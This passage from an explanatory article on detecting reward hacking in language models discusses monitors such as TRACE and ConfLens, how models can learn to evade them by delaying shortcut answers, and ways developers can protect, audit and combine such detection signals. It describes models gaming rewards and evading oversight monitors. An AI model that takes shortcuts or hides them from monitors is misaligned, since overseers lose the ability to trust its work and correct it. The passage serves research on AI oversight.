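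A penalty on settling depth would have similar problems. If developers rewarded a high deep-thinking ratio, a model could raise it by writing more words that settle late, without changing how it chose its answer. Researchers have also found that models can learn to evade monitors that read their hidden states.

### Can developers protect the signal?

The simplest protection is to keep the detector out of the reward. This sets $\lambda$ to zero in the calculation above, so open and delayed shortcuts earn the same reward and the model has no incentive to hide the shortcut. Both still earn more than honest work, however, so the model will keep learning to take the shortcut. A flag is more useful as a reason to repair the task. If developers remove the leaked answer or fix the grader, neither shortcut earns the reward any longer, and the honest solution earns the most.

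Developers can also indirectly favor shortcuts that the detector misses. If they train several versions of a model and release the one with the highest reward among those that raise few flags, they will prefer a version with delayed shortcuts to an honest one. Repairing only the loopholes that the detector finds may also leave those that take a long time to exploit. These effects should be weaker than a penalty at every training step, because developers make far fewer such choices.

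Developers could also hold some measures back for occasional audits, but these have to differ from the ones they use every day. ConfLens would be a poor backup for TRACE because both force an answer at points along the same chain, so a model that has learned to delay its answer could fool both. Wang and colleagues suggest a variation that might work better for complex loopholes: making the model wrap up its reasoning quickly instead of answering at once. A model that normally looks up the tag at the end might then do so early. But each time an audit affects which model the developers choose, the held-back measure loses some of its independence.

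If training changes the signal unintentionally, the baseline has to be measured again at each checkpoint. Suppose the average TRACE score on clean questions rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because the model has become more capable. A threshold based on the old average would flag an honest response that scores 0.65, while one based on the new average would not. Both would flag a copied answer that scores 0.95. Once the clean average approaches 0.95, as it might for Astra on GPQA Diamond, even an updated threshold is of little use.

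Repeating the same tests on every version of a model would at least reveal changes in these signals. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, AISI warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some losses could go unnoticed. Shared tests would help. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's evaluation suite, along with a filter that makes the results less sensitive to noise.

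Training can sometimes repair a damaged signal. Bakker and Anwar add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model isn't trained against a detector. Monitorability improved in all three of their damaged test models, one of which had learned to evade a monitor. However, a chain of thought that contains an argument for a copied answer is also informative about that answer, so the reward doesn't by itself favour an honest account of where the answer came from. The experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about whether this kind of training would carry over to real use.

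Combining signals helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flag 10% of honest responses, and a response counts as suspicious only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, together they catch 81% of shortcuts and wrongly flag 1% of honest responses. When 1% of responses are shortcuts, about 45% of the joint flags are correct, compared with 8% for one detector.

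Early answering, probes and confidence curves probably make correlated errors, because an easy question can trigger all of them. If they wrongly flag the same honest responses, combining them doesn't help. Combining early answering with a text monitor would work better, because the monitor performs best on shortcuts that take some work to carry out. If the cue is known, falsifying it would help even more, because an answer that matches the false cue shows that the model copied it, even if the model had learned to wait until the last line to do so.
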